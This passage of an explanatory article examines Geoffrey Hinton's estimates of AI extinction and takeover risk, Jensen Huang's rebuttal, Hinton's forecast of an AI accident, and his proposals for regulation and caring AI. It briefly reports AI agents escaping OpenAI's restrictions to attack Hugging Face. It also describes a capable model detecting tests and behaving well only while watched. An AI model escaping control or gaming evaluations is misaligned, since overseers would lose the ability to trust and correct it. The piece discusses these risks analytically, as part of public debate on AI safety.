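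### How likely he thinks it is

Interviewers keep asking Hinton for a probability, though none of this reasoning produces one. His answers refer to different events over different periods, and news reports often fail to distinguish between them.

In December 2024 Hinton told BBC radio that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of causing human extinction within 30 years. In the CBS interview four months later, he gave the same range for the chance of AI eventually taking control from people. An AI could take control without killing everyone, so one would expect the second figure to be higher. *Are we creating alien beings?*, Digital Watch's report of his conversation with the journalist Nicholas Thompson, gives a third estimate, a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years. He added that "these numbers are all just gut feelings".

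The Newsnight interview followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who had put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Hinton told Derbyshire that 10% did not seem unreasonable and that it would be silly to say only 1%. He also said that nobody knows how to estimate the chance.

If Hinton accepted Coxon's ten-year period along with the figure, he had become considerably more worried, although the percentage hardly changed. A constant annual risk *r* adds up to 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ over *n* years, so a total of 10% to 20% over 30 years means about 0.35% to 0.74% a year, while 10% over ten years means about 1.05% a year. The real risk would presumably vary with what AI can do in a given year, but a probability is hard to interpret without knowing the period it covers.

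The same difficulty applies to the lowest figure attributed to him. *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026), an interview from a science festival in Tenerife that El País published on 21 October 2026, quotes him in its headline as seeing "a 1% chance it will destroy us". Six weeks earlier he had called 1% silly, and eight days earlier the Guardian had printed his defence of taking a 10% risk seriously. He may have changed his mind, or he may have meant a shorter period, a narrower kind of disaster or a world that had taken precautions. The headline doesn't make clear which, so it is not good evidence that he has lowered his 10–20% estimate.

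### Huang's attack and the forecast of an accident

Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. In September 2026, he said of Hinton on Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast, "All of his predictions have been wrong." Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that Huang also dismissed the figure of 10% to 20% as "not grounded on science".

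Huang could have cited Hinton's well-known remark at a 2016 Toronto conference that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and Hinton has since conceded that he spoke too broadly and got the timing wrong. But "all" is too strong, because Hinton bet his career on neural networks when most of his colleagues thought they would never work. On general-purpose AI, he has repeatedly erred in the other direction, expecting it to arrive later than he now does.

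Hinton replied in an interview with Leyland Cecco, which the Guardian published on 13 October. He said he had not predicted anything specific but had pointed to a serious risk. If you heard that a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, he said, "you wouldn't get on the bus". He added that people had recently dismissed the idea of rogue AI agents talking to one another as science fiction, "and it's all happened". The Guardian linked the interview to a July 2026 incident in which AI agents escaped OpenAI's restrictions and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

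The bus comparison answers part of Huang's complaint. A bus that has arrived safely so far may still be dangerous, so the absence of a catastrophe does not refute a 10% risk. But the comparison assumes the 10% figure, and Huang is right that no scientific method produced it, as Hinton himself says. It also implies that AI development should stop, since a sensible passenger would stay off that bus, whereas Hinton wants development to continue under regulation. His remark to Cecco that "if it takes over, you don't get a second chance" is a better argument, because it gives a reason for caution even at a much lower probability.

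Three weeks later Hinton told Robert Booth, in a Guardian interview published on 3 November, that he expected a large AI accident that year or the next. *El 'padrino' de la IA* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster RT, put the forecast in its headline as a coming "Chernóbil". Other outlets led with different parts of the interview. 虎嗅's *“AI教父”最新警告* (2026) led with the fear that AI could tear society apart, and TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off’* with his doubt that anyone should have developed it. TechRadar also links the predicted accident to his view that governments may not regulate AI properly until something serious has happened. The dangers he raised included a shutdown of the world's financial systems and large power failures.

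The forecast runs out at the end of 2027, but Hinton did not define how large the accident must be, so people could still dispute whether he was right. Such an accident also would not settle whether people will lose control of AI. People contained the damage at Chernobyl, at great cost, and then changed how they ran reactors. An AI accident of that kind would show that developers had put dangerous systems into use, but people would still be in control afterwards. Hinton repeated the comparison later that month to Siobhan Kennedy of Channel 4 News, whose article is titled *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026). He was also pleased that Anthropic was warning of the dangers of its own technology.

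### Approval before release, and AI that cares

In 2023 Hinton had no solution to offer. By late 2026 he had two main proposals, one for governments and one for researchers.

Hinton wants governments to have independent evaluators test AI models before companies release them. After he briefed American senators in September 2026, he told the Atlantic that they had responded well to a comparison with the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a medicine is safe enough to sell. He compares regulation to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes, and says its purpose is "not to stop people developing things". He told Hoover that the proposal to let companies regulate themselves was absurd. His forthcoming book, *Smarter Than Us*, opens with a letter from a mother whose teenage daughter could not sleep because of his warnings. He advises ordinary readers to demand regulation.

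The comparison with medicines is helpful but incomplete. Unlike a drug, a sufficiently capable AI might detect that it was being tested and behave well until the test was over, so evaluators would need ways to examine the model's internals or test it without it detecting the test. A model can also do damage during training, before anyone has applied for approval. On 13 October, Hinton, Bengio and about 400 other scientists signed an open letter that comes closer to dealing with this second problem. According to Constantin, they ask for an international body that would set standards for containing AI models that can hack, and would keep a record of failures.

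Hinton proposes that researchers build AI that cares about people. The title of Robert Gorgonio's 2026 article for IBTimes UK, *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'*, sums up the alternative. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton had said that developers should give AI something like a mother's instincts. A baby can't overpower its mother, but it gets its way because she can't bear the sound of its crying. As for the switch, a system like this would not need a penalty for harming people, because their welfare would be its goal.

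LeCun commented that this was a simplified version of what he had been saying for years, and listed empathy and submission to humans among the guardrails he would build in. But the two proposals differ more than his comment suggests. LeCun's machine would obey people, whereas a mother doesn't obey her baby and will take scissors away from it however loudly it cries. If Hinton's plan worked, people might be safe and well looked after, but they could no longer overrule the system looking after them. That would still be a loss of control, and Hinton seems to have concluded that it is the best outcome available once machines are much more intelligent than people. He doesn't claim to know how to build such a system.
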